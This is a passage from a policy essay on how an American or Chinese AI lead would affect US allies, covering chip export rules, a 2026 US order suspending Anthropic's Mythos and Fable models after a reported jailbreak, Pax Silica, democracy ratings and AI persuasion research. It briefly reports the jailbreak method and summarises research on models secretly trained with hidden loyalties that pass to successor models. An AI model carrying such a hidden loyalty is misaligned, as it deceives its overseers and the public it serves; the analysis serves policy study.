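The two accounts have similar implications for allies, because a regime that wanted only its own safety could still try to push America out of Asia. If it succeeded, South Korea and Australia would lose their protector, even if Beijing didn't care how they chose their governments. China has no claim to European territory, but its companies have supplied Russia with machine tools and electronics that help it fight in Ukraine. In 2024 NATO's leaders called China a "decisive enabler" of that war. Beijing may do this only to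 avoid facing America without a strong partner, but the danger to Poland is much the same.

A party that fears for its rule may also fear criticism from abroad. In November 2020, the Chinese embassy in Canberra gave journalists a list of 14 grievances. Some concerned trade and investment, while others objected to hostile reporting in the Australian press and to public funding for a think tank critical of China. Australia would have given up part of its self-government if it had restricted its press to protect its wine exports, even though Beijing saw its own aim as defensive and was not asking Australia to become a one-party state.

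Taiwan is the most serious test of the view that China's limited aims should reassure allies, because Kang and his co-authors count control of the island among those aims. Their being limited is therefore no comfort to the Taiwanese. A Chinese law of 2005 authorises force to prevent Taiwan's independence, and China's armed forces have rehearsed blockades around the island several times since 2022. American intelligence officials have said that Xi told the military to be ready to invade by 2027, though this does not mean he has decided to do so. If China attacked, other allies would face the loss of most of the world's supply of advanced chips, and Japan and Australia might be drawn into a war.

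A Chinese lead in AI could make an attack more likely, because Chinese commanders might believe they could blind American forces quickly. It could also make an attack less urgent, because a country that expects to grow stronger has a reason to wait. I can't find evidence that settles which effect would be stronger, and much would depend on whether Beijing expected its lead to last.

If China led by some months, it would probably go on as it does now, pressing particular governments over Taiwan, dissidents and technology bans, and threatening particular companies. Allies could still turn to American models. What China would do with a decisive lead is much harder to predict. Aims that are limited partly because other countries can resist might grow once those countries no longer could, and a later Chinese leader could change them with few checks at home. So even an ally that believes China's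 current aims are limited has good reason to fear a decisive Chinese lead, though much less reason to fear a narrow one.

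## How Washington has used its lead with allies

A Chinese lead is still hypothetical, but the United States already leads, and its government has decided several times which allies may use American chips and models. These decisions do not follow one plan. In under two years, Washington rationed AI chips among its allies, stopped rationing them, promoted American AI abroad, cut off every foreign user of two models and then restored their access.

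### From rationing chips to selling them

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers that determined how many advanced AI chips they could buy. *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate* (Combs, 2025) lists the 18 countries in the top tier, which the limits hardly affected. This tier included Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and ten EU members. The other 17 EU members were outside the top tier, including NATO members Poland, Greece and the three Baltic states. Most second-tier countries could each buy about 50,000 top chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre companies.

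The administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in places it trusted. The European Commission protested that the EU was a security partner and should be able to buy American chips without limits. Combs reports that among American companies, Anthropic defended the rule, while Nvidia and Microsoft lobbied for a complete overhaul.

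In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. One reason it gave was the harm to relations with dozens of second-tier countries. The Commerce Department did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Poland therefore never reached its limit, but its government learned that America's promise to defend Poland had not put the country among those that could buy chips freely.

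The Trump administration preferred to sell American AI abroad. Under an executive order of July 2025, the Commerce Department invites groups of American companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications. The packages it chooses receive diplomatic support and government loans. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in a talk published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that American-led systems must become "the global default". He also accused America's opponents of using dependency to control other countries. Trump came close to doing the same in August 2025, when he threatened new tariffs and restrictions on American chips for countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought unfair to American companies.

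### Which allies got Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations, so allied governments had to ask for it. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only a few countries, including Britain, could run evaluations at first. EU institutions publicly demanded access. Meanwhile, American agencies, including the National Security Agency, tested Mythos for cyber defence and spying. In one government test, Stanciuc reports, the model found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. European defence ministries that heard of this would have wanted the same test on their own networks.

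Britain probably got the model first because its AI Security Institute had been testing frontier models for years and Anthropic could use the results. Most allies had no comparable institute. In early June, Anthropic announced that it was extending access to fifteen partner countries, and many more allied governments seemed about to get the model.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. The government had helped test it and approved the release, according to a person close to the company quoted in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

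Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic gave any "foreign person" access to its Mythos or Fable models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order applied regardless of location, so it covered Germans in Boston as well as Berlin, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check nationalities in time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans.

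According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its other models kept working. A law firm in Lyon, for example, could go back to the model it had used the week before, and was unlikely to have rebuilt its work around Fable after three days. People using Mythos to find flaws in their own networks lost more, because the substitutes were weaker.

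Bloomberg, in the Straits Times article, reported that Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, in the iTnews article, reported his warning that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Both reports can be right, since Lutnick named a danger but did not explain what had happened to cause it.

Anthropic believed the cause was a jailbreak. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the warning to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it to officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also builds competing models. According to Anthropic, the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public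 models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company.

The legal basis was new, as lawyers at Mayer Brown explain in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on goods that foreign military intelligence might obtain. The Commerce Department had previously tried to control model weights, but never a model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software remotely did not count as an export if no technology or source code changed hands. The lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking ability gave the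 department some factual grounds for concern, but they find no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever the country or purpose. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Washington eased the restrictions for American organisations first. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The list covered about 100 organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. An allied power company therefore waited at least five days longer for Mythos than an American one on the list.

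In return, Anthropic agreed to actively look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards for releasing these and future models, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. Foreign governments were not parties to this arrangement, although it affects when their agencies will get the next model.

### Access since June

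Only a few days after the order, allied leaders met Trump at the G7 summit in France, where they discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the strongest American models. Access was again a concern at NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc, writing just before the summit, expected the official programme to barely mention it and allies to argue about it in the corridors. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, stressed that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first, though this is true only of allies who have the model.

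OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. In June, it delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, did not object to long safety tests but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Because the government had requested the delay rather than ordered it, foreign governments had nothing to appeal against.

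Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington in June. His main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he returned without even an informal guarantee, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*. Reiners wrote in October that controls on frontier models had only tightened since the G7 talks. That overlooks the lifting of the June order, but he is right that the talks had not produced a scheme allies could rely on.

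### Pax Silica

Viola had travelled to Washington to sign the EU up to Pax Silica. The United States launched the group in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Canada has been left out, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists this among the criticisms of the group. A separate statement on AI opportunity, which has 35 signatories, mostly encourages the use of AI. Helberg presented it as an alternative to treating AI mainly as something to restrict.

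The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long. Signatories say they will cooperate on supply chains, from minerals and energy to frontier models, and will respond to unfair trade practices with "complementary actions as appropriate". They recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology. They promise only that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners the full range of AI technology, and the text does not define a trusted partner, set a timetable or provide a procedure for complaints.

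The word "respective" matters to countries with their own chokepoints because it leaves each government in charge of its export rules. France had objected to the EU's entry. It called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). France dropped its objection after receiving informal assurances that members need not copy American chip controls, Reiners reports. The EU signed on 23 June, according to ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall*. Fable and Mythos had by then been off for eleven days.

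Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed Pax Silica on the same day. According to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026), the Dutch trade minister used the trip to lobby against a bill in Congress that would let Washington restrict what ASML sells to China and which machines it services there. The bill covers deep ultraviolet machines, an older type than EUV. Joining did not settle the dispute, but it gave the Dutch another place to argue their case.

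In November the group produced a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints in full. Its signatories agree that they should protect "sensitive technologies", whose theft or transfer could give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage over the participants, and "critical infrastructure", which includes the ports, networks and power supplies that AI supply chains need. They plan five working groups, including ones on innovation policy and the security of AI systems. The Emirati state news agency WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what these groups might deliver within six months.

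No EU country signed in San Francisco. This is probably weak evidence of European reluctance, because the event was for founders, and the ten signatories are the same ten that had joined Pax Silica by the time India signed in February (News India Times, *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration*, 2026). Still, the countries now shaping the working groups include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but not Germany or the Netherlands.

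Even founding members of the group are not guaranteed easier access to American chips. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the same day BIS announced a new licence rule for chips that covers most shipments to Singapore. Washington had a serious reason for the rule, because Chinese customers were renting chips there, but its closest partners in the group almost certainly noticed the timing.

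Pax Silica has had few practical results so far. Bean points to a training project with Stanford University and a pilot to speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama. A planned investment fund would draw on SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates, so America's partners would provide much of the money. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the original declaration a signal to the rest of the world, with no new policy on chips. Joining requires little of an ally and may bring some useful contracts, but membership would not have kept Mythos running in June.

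### Earlier cut-offs

The June order was the first American cut-off of frontier AI, but allies had already seen an American company restrict the use of other technology they relied on. Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, has carried much of Ukraine's military communication since 2022. That September, Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea to attack the Russian fleet with sea drones. Musk refused because he did not want SpaceX to take part in a major act of war. In February 2023, SpaceX's president said the company had acted to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones.

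A company made those decisions, and Ukraine's army would have been much worse off without Starlink. But in February 2025 Reuters reported that American government negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting it off while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals deal. Musk called the report false. The Guardian's *Europe is starting to break up with US big tech* lists his use of Starlink to influence the war among the reasons for Europe's new worry about American technology.

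In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. *The path to digital autonomy*, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, states as fact that Microsoft withdrew its services from him. Microsoft denies that it ever stopped or suspended services to the court, but acknowledges that it was in contact with the court throughout a process that ended with the sanctioned official's disconnection. The dispute is therefore mainly about who disconnected him.

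Later sanctions had similar effects on judges. The Guardian reports that one judge, Beti Hohler, lost her credit cards and her accounts with American companies. American firms may not serve people under these sanctions, even in an allied country such as the Netherlands and even if the firms want to keep them as customers. The court has since decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

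### A safety measure or a show of control?

Reiners argues that Washington hit its allies by accident in June, rather than to show them who controls the technology. He describes the order as a hasty response to a supposed jailbreak, in which officials used export controls because they had no other tool. In an editorial reprinted by The Straits Times as *AI has granted America vast new powers*, The Economist also thinks that officials probably wanted the models turned off for everyone and named foreigners to achieve that. But it considers the demonstration of power more important than the motive.

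The two readings lead to different expectations:

| | If it was a safety measure | If it was a show of control | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands on allies | None | Concessions on trade, laws or China | No public demand |
| American users | Lose access too | Keep access | Lost it, but about 100 organisations got Mythos back first |
| Price of lifting the order | Changes by Anthropic | Changes by allies | Promises by Anthropic |
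| Other companies | Similar caution | Restrictions aimed at foreigners | GPT-5.6 went only to vetted partners |
| Afterwards | Some effort to spare allies next time | No promise of access | No promise to the EU |

Most of this evidence suggests an accident. A government that wanted to frighten Germany would have had little reason to switch off models in the United States, or to lift the order without asking Germany for anything. The last row is harder to interpret, because Washington might refuse a guarantee either because it wants leverage or because it would need to act quickly if someone found a truly dangerous flaw.

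Officials' comments are consistent with restrictions meant to protect security, to preserve American dominance, or to do both. Asked about the restrictions at the Pax Silica summit in June, a State Department representative said that American dominance in technology was compatible with protecting critical technologies, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Helberg said at the summit that the government managed the release of advanced models carefully so that friends and partners would not suffer attacks. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but those partners may have wanted a say in the decision.

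A third possibility is that the target was Anthropic. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then labelled it a supply-chain risk. This dispute may well have made officials quicker to act, but it does not explain why OpenAI, which Washington treated more gently, also had to hold back a model that month.

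If the order was an accident, even loyal allies would be exposed to mistakes in an American process they have no part in. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else. The law makes such accidents more likely because export controls apply to foreigners. As long as officials lack a clear power to stop an unsafe model at home, they may again respond to a scare inside the United States with an order against people outside it. Amodei wants officials to have the legal power to block releases, which could help allies too, provided it did not single out foreigners.

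If the order was a show of control, loyalty would help allies keep access, but they would also have to change their own policies. They might have to drop a digital tax or follow American rules on trade with China. A cut-off used this way could last much longer than 18 days, because its length would depend on when the ally gave in.

I think the June order was more likely an accident than a deliberate attempt at control. That is only partly reassuring, because an official who wants to put pressure on an ally now has a letter to copy. The next restricted model will be a better test of Washington's intentions. If close allies receive it on the same terms and at the same time as American organisations, the June order will look more like a mistake. If access depends on allies' tax laws or their membership of rival groupings, the case for deliberate control will be much stronger.

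### What allies receive, and why cut-offs are costly

Allies also benefit considerably from American technological strength, often without visible conditions. Before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American agencies gave their allies detailed warnings of the attack, which several European governments doubted would come. Better AI should make such intelligence more useful, and allies that receive the reports benefit even without access to the model. But Washington can withhold this help. In March 2025, after Trump and Ukraine's president quarrelled at the White House, it suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. It resumed sharing when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. The suspension is a clearer case of deliberate pressure than the June order, though Ukraine is not a treaty ally of the United States.

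Allies have shared in the defensive use of AI as well, through Britain's early tests of Mythos and through repairs to common software.

Investment is the most visible benefit. In September 2025 American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain, largely in data centres and other AI infrastructure, alongside a technology agreement between the two governments. By December Washington had put the agreement on hold because it wanted concessions on British trade barriers, including food standards and a digital services tax. According to the Economist's editorial, OpenAI also paused a British data-centre project in April 2026, citing regulation and energy costs.

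The strongest protection against cut-offs may be the amount of business American companies do abroad. Anthropic says that 80 per cent of its consumer use is outside the United States. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together hold about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, according to the Centre for European Reform. Some of those customers could leave if they feared that services might stop suddenly. Brussels is already discussing a law that would make member states assess the risk of a foreign government interrupting cloud-based public services. Reiners adds that a White House intent on coercing allies has ways to do it that would hurt the United States less than ordering its most profitable companies to turn customers away.

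This commercial interest did not prevent the June order, but it probably helped shorten it. It also protects business access better than defence access, because keeping the best hacking model from Germany's cyber command would cost American companies little. The Economist therefore expects a hierarchy like the one in fighter aircraft, where America kept the F-22 for itself and sold its allies the F-35. American agencies would have the best models, allies the next best, and everyone else a weaker version with heavy safeguards.

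Being second in that hierarchy may be good enough for most of what governments do. It is more worrying in cyber defence, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender's model missed. An ally with the second-best model would be safe from most criminals, but it would still have to trust whichever country had the best one.

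## What an American lead does to democracy in America and among its allies

An ally that relies on American AI has to trust future American governments as well as the present one. It has to assume that America will remain a democracy and stay out of its allies' politics, and advanced AI could make both less likely.

### Ruling without other people's cooperation

A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to obey him, officials to carry out his orders and enough citizens to keep working and paying taxes. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back from using force, which helped lawmakers get into the chamber and vote within hours to end martial law.

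*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could remove this obstacle. An army could replace soldiers with machines that obey whoever heads it, leaving nobody in the chain of command to refuse an illegal order. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the model could pass this loyalty on to the successors it helped build. Or a small group could keep the strongest model to itself and use it to do the work of thousands of hackers and planners before anyone else had a defence.

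Voters could lose influence in a similar way. If machines did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing a few AI companies, and a general strike would do it little harm.

Allies could also import an American model that has a secret loyalty and use it, for example, to run their armies' logistics.

AI cannot yet replace people in most of these roles, and other checks remain. American officers swear an oath to the Constitution, individual states run elections, and several companies compete at the frontier. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. They also want outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the strongest systems. Much of this currently depends on the companies' goodwill. Training a model to obey the law also requires settling what the law is, which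 is hardest when a president and the courts disagree.

### Ratings of American democracy

American checks on power weakened in 2025, according to the two best-known ratings of democracy. One comes from V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 experts worldwide. Its main index combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and limits on the executive. In V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) concluded that the United States was no longer a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than 50 years. The score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in one year, to its lowest point in over a century. The scores for elections remained stable "for now".

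Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives a milder verdict. Analysts at Freedom House, an American non-profit, score each country, and advisers and regional specialists then check their conclusions, according to Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026). The United States fell from 84 to 81 points out of 100 and is still "Free". It received full marks for the opposition's chance of winning power, but only two points out of four for whether elected representatives determine policy. The low score reflected Congress's frequent failure to do its work while the president issued more than 220 executive orders and withheld money that Congress had approved. Freedom House noted that no other "Free" country fell further, though one fell as far. Over 20 years the American score has dropped by 12 points and the EU average by 4, according to Democracy Without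 Borders.

Both ratings depend on judgement. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little sign of a worldwide democratic decline, and that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that such measures miss subtler damage. Trump's supporters see some of the same events as an elected president taking control of unelected agencies.

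The headline claim that American democracy is back to its 1965 level also needs care, since many Black Americans in the South could not vote until that year. Nord and colleagues call today's situation fundamentally different. But in both ratings, the damage is mainly to the relation between president and Congress, and some of it, such as the withheld money, is documented. Damage there is bad for allies because the executive decides who gets American chips and models.

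Some allies are becoming less democratic too. Nord and colleagues count seven EU members and Britain among them, so an American lead could also give powerful tools to allied governments that misuse them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether an AI company can refuse its own government. Anthropic was negotiating a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and wanted to bar the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic,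 according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force Anthropic to provide its technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that Judge Rita Lin in California pointed out the contradiction. She suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on four of its five claims in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and that the company had no hidden access to models running in national security systems.

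The government did better in Washington, where an appeals court voted 2–1 on 25 September to uphold a separate designation under a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block military tasks, whatever its motives. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but that the ruling does not shut Anthropic out of the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

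Both sides had a point about democracy. It is uncomfortable for a private company to decide what an elected government's army may do, and a supplier that could secretly change a military model is close to the danger that Davidson and his co-authors describe. But as Lin said, the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Punishing a company for refusing and for criticizing the government discourages other companies from refusing.

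An American court restrained the government within about a month, which would be hard to imagine in China, but after the appeals ruling the restraint is only partial. Anthropic's refusal was also a weak check, because the Pentagon could still use another company's model for the same purposes. Allies have even less reason to feel protected. Anthropic wanted to prevent surveillance of Americans, so its conditions would not have covered a Belgian's messages.

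### The November elections

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By the next morning they had gained 19 seats in the House and flipped seven in the Senate, where they led 54 to 44 with two races undecided, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). They won even though Texas, Missouri and North Carolina had redrawn their districts at Trump's request to give Republicans about seven more seats. California had responded with a map meant to give Democrats five more.

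The Democrats' House victory is the best recent evidence that American voters can still take power away from a governing party, and it supports the ratings' finding that elections have held up better than other checks. From 3 January, the new House can demand documents and testimony and begin impeachment (Hindustan Times, *Democrats win US House control, inch closer to Senate majority*, 2026). For example, it could ask officials why they cut off allied users of Mythos in June.

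But the president keeps control of the executive branch and his veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and removing a president takes two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes, so the Democrats cannot do either alone. His administration will still make most decisions about export controls and military contracts until 2029. A different party would not necessarily treat allies better, since a Democratic administration left 17 EU members outside the top tier for chips.

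### Pressure on allied laws

America can affect its allies' democracy without becoming less democratic itself, most directly by making trade depend on their laws. The clearest example is Canada, whose parliament had passed a 3 per cent tax on large digital companies' revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada dropped it two days later. The talks resumed, but Trump ended them again in October over a television advertisement, so Canada got only a few months of negotiation in return for giving up the tax.

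The EU has resisted more. In an August 2025 trade statement it promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but maintained that its main laws on online platforms were not up for negotiation. In December it fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million for breaking one of those laws, partly over misleading "verified" badges. Washington's trade office then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, including the AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, among them Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law. The EU did not withdraw the fine.

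The effect of this pressure on European AI law is harder to judge. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. American officials and companies had attacked the Act, but the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, had also asked for a two-year pause. The Commission might well have proposed the delay without American threats. A government is entitled to change its mind about a bad law, and some American complaints about cost and complexity are reasonable.

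An AI lead gives Washington a threat beyond tariffs, which hurt an ally's exporters. Cutting off access to a model could stop work in the ally's own banks and ministries. There is no public case yet of Washington offering access in return for repealing a law, although Trump's August 2025 threat to restrict chip exports over digital rules came close.

China also uses trade this way, as its list of grievances against Australia showed. It has no promise of military protection to withdraw, and it cannot yet threaten to withhold an AI model that an American ally could not replace. A large Chinese lead in AI would make that threat possible.

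### Dependence in government and the news

A government that uses a foreign model in its work also gives the supplier some influence over its routine judgements, even if the supplier never threatens it. Officials who ask a model to summarise 10,000 public comments on a law will usually read only the summary. If the model consistently leaves out one kind of objection, ministers may never hear it.

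Suppliers can change a model's behaviour suddenly. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's standing instructions. Users noticed because the answers were absurd, but a small change in how Grok described a political party would have been much harder to notice.

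Governments can influence models too. An American executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only models that are "ideologically neutral" and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. It is far milder than China's requirement to uphold socialist values, because it covers only federal purchases and lets companies sell other versions elsewhere. But a company that prefers to maintain one model may sell allies the same version it sells the American government.

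The problem with AI assistants as a source of news has so far been mostly poor quality. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers from four American assistants. They found at least one significant fault in 45 per cent of the answers. The study does not show a political slant, but readers in allied countries who get their news from these assistants depend on a few foreign companies for corrections as well as for facts.

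Switching away from an AI supplier is hard even for the Pentagon. In March, after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the military was still using it to support the bombing of Iran, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. An allied ministry with fewer engineers would probably find switching harder.

China has little of this influence, because few allied ministries run on its software. An open-weight Chinese model may be slanted, but once a ministry has downloaded it, Beijing cannot change it remotely. Social media is the exception, because the Chinese company ByteDance controls TikTok in Europe and can decide which videos its users see. If ByteDance favoured a political party, outsiders would struggle to prove it.

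### Persuasion by AI

The strongest evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers from Oxford and the British government's AI Security Institute ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a partner who tried to persuade them. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a human or AI partner, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

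| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | Extra shift caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by about four points.

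The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver quickly. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

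In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

These experiments measured attitudes rather than votes. The participants were also paid, while a campaign would have to find voters willing to debate a chatbot for 14 minutes. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Most people can move 1.9 points on an attitude scale without changing sides, so a shift of that size does not mean that 1.9 per cent of the vote would change. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence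 dialogues*, ran experiments closer to real elections, during the Canadian and Polish campaigns of 2025. Their chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points, but these experiments also measured stated preferences rather than ballots.

If every party in an allied election used equally good models, much of the effect might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the suppliers would still have power, because they could decide which positions their models will argue for. An American lead matters here because the most popular assistants in allied countries are American, as were all the models in the experiments. An administration whose National Security Strategy favours "cultivating resistance" to Europe's present course might one day be tempted to pressure those companies. There is no evidence that it has done so over AI models, and a company caught slanting its models' answers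 would lose many foreign customers.

More ordinary attempts to influence voters have had modest results. Before Germany's election of February 2025, Elon Musk told Germans to vote for the far-right AfD and interviewed its leader on X. The party won 20.8 per cent, only slightly more than it had been polling before he endorsed it.

China could use fake accounts to spread persuasive AI-written claims, and it would not need the best American model, since a much weaker one can also produce claims quickly. In June 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to write political comments, though few real people had responded. Beijing cannot decide how the assistants that most allied citizens already use and trust answer their questions. It could if Chinese assistants became the default, which a large Chinese lead would make more likely.

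### Can voters still replace the leader?

Supporters of an American lead can accept most of this and still argue that Americans can remove a bad government, while the Chinese people cannot remove the Communist Party. The November elections strengthen that argument. If one administration mistreats an ally, the ally has a fair chance of dealing with a different one within four years, and American courts, newspapers and opposition parties may help in the meantime.

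Allies benefit indirectly from American elections, because Americans choose the new government and seldom vote on how Washington treats Denmark. Elections also remove governments that allies like. The change of government in 2025 ended limits on chip exports to Poland, but it also brought American threats over European digital law. Regular elections protect an ally from permanent mistreatment much better than from sudden changes in policy.

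As the American lead in AI grows, the United States gains more power over its allies, and the advantage its democracy offers them becomes less certain. Elections work because a defeated leader cannot govern without soldiers, officials and workers who accept the result. If AI could replace most of these people, the government in office at the time might be able to decide whether it ever faced a real election again.

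Even a small risk would accumulate. Suppose, only as an illustration, that once such systems existed each four-year presidential term carried a 5 per cent chance of someone using them to make his power permanent. Over five terms the chance would be about 23 per cent. An ally should take that seriously, but it is still a much better prospect than a lead held by a party that already allows no one to vote it out. (One-party states do sometimes change. China after Mao became much less dangerous to its own people, but that depended on rivals within the party, whom AI could also make easier to control.)

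The way America builds the strongest AI systems may matter to allies as much as the size of its lead over China. If Congress, the courts and several competing companies could all see and use these systems, a president would find it hard to turn the systems against them. A single secret project under the president would make a coup much easier, even if it gave America the same lead over China.

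## Whether the race costs allies more than the lead brings

An ally can prefer an American lead to a Chinese one and still oppose a race to get it. Mateusz's *Counter considerations on AI arms races* separates two claims that people often treat as one: that a decisive American advantage would be good, and that trying to get it is America's best bet even after its rivals react. A government could accept the first claim and still think the attempt too dangerous, because China might respond with its own project or even an attack.

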